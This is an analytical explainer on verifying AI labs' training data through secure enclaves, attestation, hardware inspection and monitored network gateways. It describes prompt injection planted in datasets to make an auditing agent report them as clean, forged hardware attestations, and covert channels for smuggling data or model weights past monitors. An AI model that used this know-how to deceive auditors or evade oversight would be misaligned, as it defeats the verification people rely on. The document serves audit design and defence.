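*Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) proposes putting all the data into the enclave, where an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, reads them. Suppose Tarn adds 200,000 documents to its training data each week, and an auditor working for the publisher wants to know whether the new documents include any of thirty unpublished novels.

1. The two sides draft a plan that lists the inputs, every program and prompt that will run, the model, and the output. The auditor's draft asks for text "similar to" the novels. Tarn objects that this could cover almost any thriller, so they settle on "copied or nearly copied". Both sign the plan.
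2. The enclave starts and generates a public key for encrypting data and a private key for decrypting them. The private key stays in the enclave. Both sides check the attestation before using the public key.
3. The publisher encrypts its novels and Tarn encrypts its documents. Both send them to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the data and checks that the auditor's files fit the plan. The model then compares the documents with the novels.
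5. A short conventional program turns the result into one bit: 0 if there is no match and 1 if there is at least one. The auditor receives only this bit. The plan also lets Tarn see which of its own documents caused a match.

In the ninth week, the answer is 1. Tarn finds that the matching document is a magazine preview that quotes two paragraphs of a novel with permission. It appeals by proposing a second question, whether every matching passage is a short quotation in a review or preview. The auditor accepts this as a fair test, and both sign it. The enclave runs the question on the same data and returns yes, and the auditor withdraws the alarm.

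Rinberg also allows another kind of appeal, in which the lab makes a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typo, and repeats the check. This makes sense for monitoring chat logs, which Rinberg also proposes, but is less suitable for training data. If Tarn has already trained on a document, correcting the copy in the enclave does not change what the model learned.

A dishonest lab could keep appealing until it found wording that cleared it. The enclave therefore records every accepted and rejected appeal in a public ledger, with a few words summarizing each accepted one. A lab that does this will leave a long series of rejections in the ledger.

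Appeals correct only false alarms. If the model misses a copied novel, the auditor receives a 0 and has no reason to object. Rinberg suggests making the model more sensitive, since appeals can clear the additional false alarms, but there could be a great many of them. If the model wrongly flags just one document in a million, a weekly batch of 200,000 documents has an 18% chance of causing a false alarm, or about nine a year. At one in 100,000, the chance rises to 86%, and the auditor learns very little from a 1 before the appeal.

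The weekly answers release at most 52 bits a year. Other formats could release far more:

| What leaves the enclave each week | Maximum in a year |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 52 bits |
| One answer with four options | 104 bits |
| Forty answers with four options each | 4,160 bits |
| A written answer of 500 characters | 208,000 bits |

The last row counts eight bits per character. Ordinary English carries much less information, but someone smuggling data out could use all eight bits.

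Appeals add to the total, because each second question releases another bit and the ledger entry can release many more. Rinberg's example of a summary, "Corrected a misspelled name.", has 28 characters and could hold up to 224 bits, over four times as much as all the weekly answers in a year. The enclave's model writes the summary, so the auditor might hide instructions in the novels that make it include some of Tarn's secrets. A fixed list of 16 possible reasons would reduce the entry to four bits.

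### What the lab has to fear

Rinberg assumes that both sides are covert parties, meaning that each may try to learn more than agreed or to manipulate the result, but does not want to be caught. Both have to trust the enclave's hardware and the model's judgement on ordinary inputs.

A cap on bits prevents the auditor from copying out whole documents, but a single bit can still be valuable. A competitor could learn from one answer whether Tarn uses a particular source or training method. The auditor can also learn something from how long an answer takes, which the 80-bit limit in Agentic Witnessing doesn't count. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this.

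Written answers need further protection because a model in an enclave can repeat sensitive inputs in them, as Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They trained a model to resist this and added a monitor that rewords any answer that still reveals sensitive information. Very little leaked in their tests, and the model's scores on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. But the data owner has to define what counts as sensitive, and a lab may not know in advance which details would help a competitor.

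The lab may also fear scope creep, where an audit about novels turns into an inspection of its suppliers. Under Rinberg's scheme, neither side can change the plan without the other's signature. Agentic Witnessing normally limits the number of questions but not their subject. Rowstron mentions that the lab could approve each question first, but then the lab would again see the questions.

Agentic Witnessing does not hide the questions well even without such approval. The lab sees the search terms because it handles the agent's searches, and it receives a log of every question at the end. Rinberg's scheme would better protect a publisher with an unpublished manuscript, since Tarn knows the general question but never sees the novels.

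### What the auditor has to fear

In Agentic Witnessing, the signed list of hashes stops Tarn from changing a file once the audit has begun, but not from submitting a false dataset at the start. To rule this out, the auditor would need a separate proof that the model was trained on the files with those hashes, such as the one in ZkAudit.

A lab can also plant text in the data to mislead the agent, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a document might contain an instruction to ignore all errors and report that the dataset is clean. Rowstron accepts that this may work and relies on deterrence. The lab has to plant the text before the audit, and once the agent reads it, the text becomes part of the signed record. Rowstron used formal verification, which checks a mathematical model of the protocol, to confirm that the lab cannot get a signed answer without the planted text appearing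 in that record.

However, only the lab can decrypt the detailed log. An auditor who suspects a trick needs the lab's cooperation or a court order to read the log, and a lab that expected to lose in court might claim to have lost the key. The auditor can ask the agent whether the files show signs of prompt injection, but a successful injection could also affect that answer.

Rinberg's scheme gives Tarn more opportunity to prepare an attack, because the model is public and Tarn can practise on its own copy until it finds text that works. Rinberg proposes two defences. The enclave could choose at random among several models, so that the planted text would have to work on all of them. Each side could also install its own secret detector, which may read the data but can output only a few bits. A secret model would be harder to practise on, but Tarn would then have to trust that the model's answers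 did not leak confidential information.

Even a reliable detector would not show whether the lab cheated, because people post examples of prompt injection online and an honest lab's web data will contain some. The lab would have to explain these on appeal, and a dishonest lab could use a public example as cover for one it planted.

Rinberg's prototype runs sample plans in a real enclave, but nobody has seriously tried to break it. It is also only a demonstration, in which anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data.

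### Data that never enter the enclave

One of Rowstron's results shows how an answer can be right about the submitted files and still mislead. Rowstron's system judged that the code for Sarathi-Serve gave no good evidence for the Sarathi-Serve paper's results, because the experiment scripts were missing. The paper had mentioned a separate version of the code for reproducing the results, but Rowstron's system had received a different version.

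The same applies to a lab that wants to hide something. Tarn could submit 200,000 clean documents each week, receive 52 correct "no match" answers, and train on the novels from another server. The answers would support a content claim about the submitted documents, but not a use or exclusivity claim. Rinberg makes a similar distinction, under which the enclave provides a positive commitment (evidence that the promised check is taking place) but not a negative commitment (evidence that nothing else is going on).

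Rinberg's remedy is to send an auditor into the lab. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already placed one of its testers inside Anthropic. In a data audit, the auditor would study the lab's systems, decide which questions matter, and set up the weekly check. At Tarn, the auditor could trace the documents from storage to the training cluster and confirm that the enclave receives its copy from the same place as the GPUs. The auditor would then return periodically to check that the connection was still in place and look for new questions. Because the weekly check reads data as they arrive, it could also cover reinforcement learning.

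There is some demand for this kind of access. According to MINT Research, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research called in July 2026 for outsiders to review the data and tasks that labs use in the later stages of training. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits of their compliance, although these audits need not include a search of their training data.

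Visits require some of the trust that the enclave was meant to make unnecessary. The visitor may see data, code and business plans that would never leave the enclave, so the lab has to trust that person not to disclose them, as it does under Proof-of-Training-Data. A lab will therefore want to restrict what the visitor sees. Rinberg describes access to the lab's data and "part of its codebase", but bases the negative commitment on access to the whole system. If Tarn decides which part to show, it can leave out the part that handles the novels.

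The time between visits is another weakness. With four visits a year, Tarn would have about three months to disconnect the check, train on the novels and reconnect it. The lab's records might reveal the interruption if the auditor knew which machines to ask about, but a visitor to Tarn's own data centre would find no trace of training on computers Tarn had secretly rented elsewhere.

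## The TEE.fail attack and trust in hardware vendors

Every audit that runs in an enclave depends on a signature from a chip. The auditor never sees the program run, so the signature is the only evidence that Tarn's machine carried out the agreed search and kept the publisher's novels private. Operators of such systems often argued that forging a signature would take expensive equipment and a specialist laboratory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company forged signatures with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Their attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to a machine, which an AI lab that owns its machines already has.

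### The chain behind a signature

An attestation contains a hash of the program, called the measurement. In Intel's version, the chip's certified key signs a second key, the attestation key, which signs a report containing the measurement. The auditor therefore relies on a chain with four links, and different parties could break different links.

| What the auditor takes on trust | Who could make it false |
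|---|---|
| Nobody has copied the chip's key | Machine owner, factory or vendor |
| The vendor certifies only genuine chips | Vendor, or a government that compels it |
| The measurement covers everything that affects the program | Whoever supplies the machine's firmware and settings |
| The auditor is connected to the machine that signed the report | Machine owner, or an attacker on the network |

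A dishonest vendor could certify a key that belongs to no real processor and give it to Tarn, and the auditor's software would accept every report Tarn signed with it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the chips they sell, although its author presents this as speculation. If they do, a government could demand those secrets. The post gives the example of national security letters, which are US demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. It is unclear whether such a letter could cover signing keys, but Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so a foreign auditor of an American lab has reason to worry.

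The third link can fail even if every key is safe. According to the same post, Google publishes the firmware for its Intel-based protected machines as a compiled file, without the source code. The host computer also supplies configuration tables for which Google publishes no signed reference values. Code in those tables can change the protected machine's memory, so an auditor could get the right measurement from a machine that does not behave as agreed.

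The audit also depends on the connection to the enclave. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on a common method of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. His team tested seven ways of tying the two together, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine machine's attestation while the user sent data to a different machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. A publisher could therefore verify a genuine enclave's attestation and still send its novels to another machine.

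### What the researchers broke

TEE.fail attacks the first link. The attacker needs control of the server's operating system and enough physical access to attach a device that records traffic between the processor and its memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues trace the weakness to a change in how vendors encrypt memory. Older enclaves on personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, vendors chose a faster method that always produces the same ciphertext when the same data is written to the same memory address. An attacker can learn enough about the hidden data from these repetitions to work out a key.

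The attack affected all three of the main vendors, though not in the same way:

- **Intel:** The researchers extracted a certified key from a fully updated server and used it to sign their own reports. This broke both SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one). According to the Ritual employee's post, one forged report contained a nonsensical measurement and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.
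- **AMD:** They extracted signing keys from a virtual machine under SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. The server used AMD's latest generation of chips, which has an extra feature to hide encrypted data from the host.
- **Nvidia:** They did not have to break the GPU. With a forged Intel report, they could pass off the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own, then run AI programs with no protection at all.

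Earlier research estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. The drop to under $1,000 matters a lot for open networks that let any hobbyist contribute a server, but less for AI audits, because a lab that spends €100 million on a training run could also have afforded $170,000.

A stolen Intel key also works away from the machine it came from, so Tarn could buy one suitable server and extract its key without touching the machine the auditor expects to use. When the weekly check begins, Tarn would run ordinary software that imitates the enclave and send the publisher a forged report. The publisher would encrypt its unpublished novels for this fake enclave, and Tarn would read them and return 0, meaning no match. The same forgery would defeat AFTUNE, because a cloud provider could report that every block had passed.

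Better protection for attestation keys would not be enough, because an attacker can also extract other secrets directly from an enclave. Chuang and colleagues did this to an enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, without using the server's attestation key. A machine's owner could in principle use the same method to try to extract the private key that decrypts an auditor's questions.

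### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat model

The researchers reported the attack to Intel in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, and lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change how these chips encrypt memory, so they will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

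The vendors had not promised full protection against physical attacks. Intel says that against an attacker with physical access, its memory encryption provides limited secrecy and no protection from altered or replayed data. The company advises users to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

This division of labour makes sense for a cloud customer, who fears an intruder who has taken over the host's software, or another customer on the same server. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 describes the same threat model, listing the operating system, firmware and other virtual machines as possible attackers. The cloud company provides locks, guards and cameras, and it has a strong commercial reason not to attack its customers. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the forum post, argues that ordering staff to steal from customers would make no sense,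 because one whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's business.

When an auditor examines a lab, the main suspect is the lab itself. The lab owns the building, employs the guards, decides which technicians may open the machines, and has a stake in the audit's result. In AVERI's test of Gemini, for example, Google was the lab and also ran the data centre. The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks therefore removes the most important attacker from the threat model.

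Attestation from a lab's own machine may still deter a covert lab, because an attack would probably involve several employees, any of whom might talk. But an auditor who suspects a malicious lab should give the attestation little more weight than a signed statement from the lab.

### Newer attacks and partial repairs

Researchers published two more ways to forge attestations in 2026.

| Attack | Access needed | Attestations forged | Vendor's response |
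|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel | Out of scope |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD | Firmware updates |
| DDRop (September 2026) | One short visit and control of the host's software | Intel | Out of scope |

The Fabricked attack is within AMD's threat model because it requires no physical access. During start-up, a malicious host changes how the processor routes memory traffic. As a result, part of the protection never takes effect, even though the chip reports that it has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* puts the attack's success rate at 100%. AMD released fixes, so an auditor should require the updated firmware.

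DDRop is more serious for audits than TEE.fail because it changes what a protected machine does, whereas TEE.fail only reads data. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 worth of parts that drops some writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data. The processor can check that the data are encrypted, but it cannot detect that they are out of date. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and then works entirely through software. The researchers say that a rogue technician, someone in the supply chain or a government could get this access.

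Intel offers a stronger memory mode that would stop an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine, but not from starting a malicious one and giving it the measurement of a trusted program. An auditor would then receive a valid signature for the wrong program. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack of its kind to work on the DDR5 memory in current cloud servers. Intel and AMD again replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

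Vendors do sometimes fix flaws that their threat models exclude. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a different flaw that requires physical access to exploit, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as an additional layer of defence. That flaw was in software that AMD could replace, but the memory weaknesses behind TEE.fail and DDRop are in the hardware, so fixing them will probably require new chips.

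### Chips altered before the lab buys them

An attacker could also hide a change in a chip's circuits before anyone installs it. For example, such a change, called a hardware trojan, could leak the signing key when the chip receives a certain input. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) treats trojans as a risk mainly during design and manufacture, and attacks that spy on a working chip as a risk mainly during later use.

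Many companies contribute to a single chip. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* explains that the designer licenses ready-made blocks from other firms and uses specialised software, the factory supplies its own library of standard parts and prints the layers, and someone then has to create the signing key. A dishonest party at any of these stages could weaken the enclave. An expert in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* points out that moving production to a friendly country does not remove the problem, because foreign agents can recruit or pressure workers there too.

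This threat is less certain than TEE.fail. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, considers hardware trojans feasible but knows of no conclusively documented case. An ordinary lab would also find it much harder to corrupt a chip factory than to open its own server. In an audit between states, though, a government might well have both the means and a motive to corrupt one.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to check a chip from design through fabrication and concludes that no single technique protects well enough. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. It also proposes that neutral bodies carry out the checks, and proposes ways for manufacturers to share evidence without revealing trade secrets.

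The tiered approach suits data audits well. A large training run uses many thousands of chips, but an enclave that searches a dataset may need only a few, so inspectors could examine those closely. But even a perfect check of the factory would not detect whether a vendor had certified a key that belongs to no genuine chip. An auditor would need separate oversight of how the vendor creates and certifies keys.

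Inspectors can take some chips apart and compare them with the design. If a factory altered 1% of a batch of 10,000, destroying 300 random chips would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided inspection always reveals the change. If it altered only the one chip meant for the audit, the chance would be 3%. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a Flashbots forum discussion, considers planting altered chips to test the inspectors. It does not settle what should happen when an inspector misses a planted chip or reports an alteration that nobody planted. X-ray or infrared imaging might allow inspectors to check a chip without destroying it, so that it could still be used, but the X-ray method is expensive.

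### A simpler security chip

An audit can also use hardware that does much less than an enclave. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a proof of concept by the start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that most servers already have.

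When the computer starts, the TPM records hashes of its firmware, start-up program and important system files. AICert then adds hashes of the training procedure, the data and the finished weights, and produces a signed certificate that ties them together. An auditor who has the data can hash them and compare the result with the certificate. A match supports a use claim without the auditor having to repeat the training. If the measured software reads only the declared files, the certificate also supports an exclusivity claim for that run.

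The demonstration had narrow limits:

- It covered fine-tuning, not training from scratch, so it left out whatever the base model had learned earlier.
- It worked only with publicly available data, on Microsoft's Azure cloud.
- No third party had audited it, and nobody had tested how well it withstood attacks.
- It could not detect poisoned data.

Aguirre and Millet overstate the method's guarantees when they call the certificates "irrefutable proof of model provenance" and say that the method does not rely on a trusted third party. The TPM in the demonstration was virtual, meaning that Azure's software imitated the chip, so the auditor had to trust Microsoft. With a physical TPM, the auditor would instead have to trust the chip's maker and whoever houses the machine. A TPM records what software a computer loaded but does not encrypt its memory, so someone with the right access could alter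 the data or weights while the program runs, and the certificate might still look correct.

In one respect, the arrangement is better than an enclave in Tarn's own building. If Tarn rents the machine from Microsoft, Tarn cannot easily open it or change the virtual TPM. An auditor who trusts Microsoft more than Tarn may therefore prefer weaker hardware in Microsoft's hands to stronger hardware in Tarn's.

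### Moving the machine out of the lab's hands

The most practical remedy is therefore to run the check on a machine housed by someone other than the lab. Vendors designed enclaves for this situation, in which the host guards the hardware and the enclave protects against malicious software. The training can stay at the lab.

The auditor then has to confirm where the machine is, because ordinary attestation does not show this. The Ritual employee's post explains that anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and obtain an Intel attestation that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. There are several proposed solutions:

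- Intel has specified an ownership endorsement, in which the company that houses a processor signs that processor's identity number. The software to use it had not shipped when the post appeared.
- Rezabek (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, ties the enclave's attestation to evidence from a TPM in the same machine. A mathematical proof shows that this works even if the host's software is malicious, under the assumptions of the model.
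- Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only a list of processors known to be in secure places.
- An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a particular processor is where its operator claims.

Human visits are too slow for a network with thousands of servers, but they would be manageable for an audit that uses three or four. None of these methods ensures that the host is honest. Proof that a machine is in Google's data centre does not reassure an auditor of Google, and several other cloud companies have invested in AI labs. Moving the machine also creates a risk for Tarn, because the new host could use an attack like TEE.fail to read Tarn's data, so both sides have to trust the host at least not to open the machine.

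### Several vendors at once

An auditor could run the same search on enclaves from different vendors and accept a "no match" only if all of them agree. Suppose an attacker has a chance *q* of breaking any one of *n* systems, and that these chances are independent. Then:

chance of a forged "no match" = *q*^*n*

chance that private data leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 5%, the results are as follows.

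| Vendors | Forged "no match" | Leak of private data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Using enclaves from more vendors makes the verdict more reliable but the data less safe, because every enclave holds a full copy and an attacker needs to break only one to read it. The two sides could avoid this with secure multi-party computation, which divides the data so that no single machine holds all of it, but this slows the search and adds a lot of network traffic. A single corrupted enclave could also report a false match and cast suspicion on an honest lab.

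The assumption that the three vendors' systems fail independently is generous. TEE.fail and DDRop both affected Intel and AMD, whose memory encryption has similar weaknesses, and Nvidia's protection failed along with Intel's. Using three vendors adds little security if one device in Tarn's server room can break every system.

### Seals, inspections and open designs

If the machine has to stay with the lab, the auditor can try to detect or prevent tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes adding a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers, and estimates that this would take one to three years to prepare. The extra processor could be fairly slow, since it would only do the checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that security features built into AI chips would have to be "unusually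 secure" to be relied on, and that insecure chips might need to be replaced.

Tarn could copy a key and remove its equipment before an inspector seals the machine. Intel's ownership endorsement could help, because a factory reset gives the processor a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. The inspector could reset the machine, have the host or another trusted party endorse its new identity, and seal it before Tarn regained access. Occasional visits without a seal would be much weaker, since someone can install a DDRop device in minutes and might remove it before the next inspection.

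Open hardware would reduce the need to trust the vendor. If a chip's full design is public, experts from any country can search it for weaknesses. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort described in the Ritual employee's post, also wants chips that do not store their signing key. Each chip would regenerate the key from tiny physical variations in its silicon, and probing the chip would tend to destroy those variations. The signing hardware alone is a four-year programme, and the full enclave still needs a feasibility study. Even then, somebody would have to check that the factory printed the published design, using the kinds of inspection that Ilhan and colleagues surveyed.

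## Neutral facilities for rivals who share no trusted chip

Inspections and open designs might persuade a company to trust a chip, but they are unlikely to persuade a government that its main rival has not tampered with the chip. Suppose Tarn's government has signed a treaty on AI and the auditor works for a rival state. Each side has chips it trusts, but there is no chip that both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for this situation. Each side uses its own processors, and simple optical parts let it watch what the other side's processors send.

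Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out a threat model for a wider system built on the same idea. In the worst case, the lab colludes with its government and every other company in its country to break the treaty's rules unnoticed. The auditor's side colludes in the same way to steal weights, code and training data. Both sides have the most advanced hacking abilities in the world. But both are covert parties, meaning that they want to avoid being caught, so a defence can work even if it catches only some attempts.

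### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

The design places a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Data travel in packets, each with a header, which holds addresses and sequence numbers, and a payload, which holds the content. The gateway hashes the payloads for the auditor and cleans the headers, because Tarn could hide messages in them. For example, a computer picks a port number from a wide range when it opens a connection, and Tarn could use that choice to smuggle out about 15 bits per connection.

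The gateway can't simply replace these numbers with predictable ones, since attackers could then hijack the connections. It needs random numbers that neither side controls, and a coin-flip protocol supplies them. Tarn's device picks a number *a*, the auditor's device picks a number *b*, and the shared number is:

*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the result is 0 where the two numbers agree and 1 where they differ. If *a* is 0110 and *b* is 1010, then *r* is 1100. The result is random as long as one side picks at random and the other side chooses without seeing that pick. An auditor who saw that *a* was 0110 could force a result of 1111 by choosing 1001. To prevent this, each device publishes a commitment to its number before either reveals one. The devices do this in bulk beforehand, so no packet has to wait.

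Traffic then passes through the following steps:

1. A device called a warden overwrites the free header fields with the next shared random numbers and sets unused bytes to zero. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.
2. A hash processor hashes the payloads in groups of packets.
3. The hashes leave on a separate optical fibre. A splitter on this fibre gives Tarn a copy of the light, so Tarn can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else went out.
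4. A re-timer controlled by Tarn sends the hashes on to the auditor at regular intervals. This stops the hash processor from leaking Tarn's secrets through small delays.
5. Both sides note when each hash arrives, and Tarn stores the data behind it.
6. Later, the auditor picks a hash and demands the data. Tarn sends them to a separate facility, which checks that they match the hash, re-runs the computation, and reports whether the results agree.

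No processor in this chain needs the trust of both sides.

| Component | Who relies on it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Random number generators | Each side relies on its own | Both commit before either reveals a number |
| Warden | Auditor, to remove Tarn's hidden messages | Both sides compare its output with the agreed numbers |
| Hash processor | Auditor, for a true record | Tarn recomputes the hashes |
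| Re-timer | Tarn, to remove hidden signals to the auditor | The hash processor compares what it sent with what came out |
| Optical splitters | Both | Both can inspect them |

The sides share only the splitters, which contain no electronics. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. By contrast, the auditor has to trust the network tap in the zero-knowledge proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

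The two sides must also agree on how many packets go into each hash. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets with one token per packet. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. Tarn keeps an index of which tokens each hash covers, so it knows what to send when the auditor names a hash. Larger groups leave fewer hashes to store but more computation to repeat for each challenge, and one hash per month would mean re-running a month's work.

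If the groups were very small, the auditor could guess their content. A model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so if each hash covered only one, the auditor could hash them all in advance and look up the answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could take a hash of ordinary text up to about seven tokens long and recover the text within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time prevents such guessing for a model's answers, but perhaps not for training data. An auditor with its own copy of a public dataset could split it into packets in the same way, hash them, and learn whether Tarn had downloaded it. Mixing a secret random number into each hash, as in an ordinary commitment, could prevent this.

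Storage should be affordable. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would send out 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives to store that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. But nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built wardens that run at that speed, but those assume that one party trusts the device.

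### What could still leak out

The gateway's main purpose is to stop Tarn from secretly running forbidden work and sending out the results. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much hidden information could still get past it from a data centre with up to 200,000 GPUs.

| Hidden channel | Worst-case estimate | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 19 bits per window, and possibly far more through their order | Fix the number and order of packets |
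| Choice of words in the model's answers | 40 megabits per second | Repeat the computation exactly |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | Look for suspicious failure rates |

The second channel is by far the largest. Because of small rounding differences, an auditor who re-runs a model can't always tell which of two words with nearly equal scores it should have chosen. Tarn can use those choices to encode about 0.1 bits per token. At 400 million tokens per second, it could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The design therefore depends heavily on exact repetition.

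### What the record says about training data

Cankaya and colleagues focus on models that serve customers, where the auditor worries about outgoing data, while a training-data audit is mostly concerned with incoming data. The gateway hashes incoming traffic too, which could greatly strengthen an exclusivity claim. If the data centre starts with empty storage and everything afterwards comes through the gateway, Tarn's training data must either be in the record or have been generated inside. The auditor could search a finite record instead of having to rule out everything Tarn might have done on those machines.

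Cankaya suggests confirming that storage is empty by filling it with random data and then requesting random pieces back at short notice. A machine that had kept something else in that space could not return the requested pieces in time. The process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of AI servers and hours for their drives. Researchers have only begun to test such wipes.

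The record would be a manageable size. At about four bytes per token, ten trillion tokens of text take up 40 terabytes, roughly what the 100,000-GPU data centre above would send out in 17 minutes. Checking the stored data against the hashes doesn't require re-running any model. At the GPU price that Schnabl and colleagues measured, having a small language model read all ten trillion tokens would cost about $12 million, and searching for exact copies would cost far less.

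However, Tarn can disguise the data it brings in. Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on hidden information in incoming traffic, because customers can send a model almost anything. Suppose Tarn sends in thirty novels as questions from thirty invented customers, then trains on the stored questions. The model answers the questions normally, so a re-run finds nothing wrong. If the auditor checks one request in a thousand, it has only a 3% chance of seeing any of the novels, and seeing one would not prove a violation because customers are allowed to submit novels. To find the novels, the auditor would have to search all incoming traffic, including real customers' private messages. It would then need evidence of whether Tarn trained on the novels.

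That evidence has to come from inside the data centre. Cankaya suggests either drawing the boundary around the whole training cluster or tapping the connections within it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that a single tap on those connections could fill a one-terabyte drive in a tenth of a second to ten seconds, so the auditor would have to keep only samples. The gateway, which would show what data Tarn brought in, would therefore work best alongside a method that shows what Tarn used, such as re-training or a signed record of training steps.

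Measuring total computation would not help much. Power meters and similar sensors can reveal a large undeclared training run, but they could not detect the extra work of training on thirty novels, which are less than a millionth of a ten-trillion-token dataset.

### What the design takes for granted

The gateway gives a complete record only if there is no other way in or out. Cankaya would have guards, cameras and sensors continuously monitor who enters the building, what they touch, and whether the machines emit suspicious radio waves or sound. Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters and sensors. Neither side would trust a chip made outside its own country, even after an inspection. Countries without an advanced chip industry would struggle to meet that condition.

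Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold hidden channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. This limit is sensible for preventing a model from being smuggled out, since a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to transfer at one kilobit per second. But thirty novels could enter at that rate in about a day and a half, so the limit gives little protection against undeclared training data.

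The design also assumes that the auditor knows about every data centre. Tarn could train on the novels at a hidden site and never touch the monitored one. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem entirely out of scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers it as part of a plan with six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
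- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

To find hidden sites, inspectors could track samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Satellite images might help, but they would miss an underground or underwater data centre. A large secret project would also need many people to keep quiet. Google DeepMind, for example, listed 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini models. The risk of a leak will fall as AI takes over more of the work, and it was never high for small additions to a dataset, since a handful of people could add thirty novels to a folder.

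### Who can run the facility?

When the auditor demands the data behind a hash, the facility that receives them must keep Tarn's secrets, give the correct answer, and delete the data afterwards. It must also be beyond the reach of both governments, because a state that leaves the treaty might seize whatever is on its territory. Three proposals divide these responsibilities differently.

| | Location | Who controls the machines | What protects both sides |
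|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral data centre | Neutral territory, possibly several countries | Both states together | Joint inspection and enclaves |
| Trusted cluster | Away from the lab's site | The auditor, in a space the lab guards | Each side secures what it cares about |
| Three-cluster facility | Inside the lab's data centre | The lab, the auditor and a third party each have a cluster they trust | The clusters must agree before a result leaves |

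The first comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, in which Harack, Trager and colleagues say they think states could verify rules on AI training within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both states would build, maintain and guard a neutral data centre. Tarn would send its data there in encrypted form, the auditor would send its secret tests, and only the results would leave. Enclaves would keep the two sides' material apart. Joint guards could stop someone from attaching a device like the one used in TEE.fail, but they could not rule out a flaw hidden in the chip at the factory. Rivals who share no trusted chip would therefore face the same problem in the neutral data centre.

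Such a facility would also be a tempting target for other countries. Harack and colleagues note that no civilian AI data centre was thought to be secure against serious attacks by a highly capable state. They suggest using several neutral facilities, so that a state that disputed a result could have it checked elsewhere. But sending the data to more sites creates more places where it could leak.

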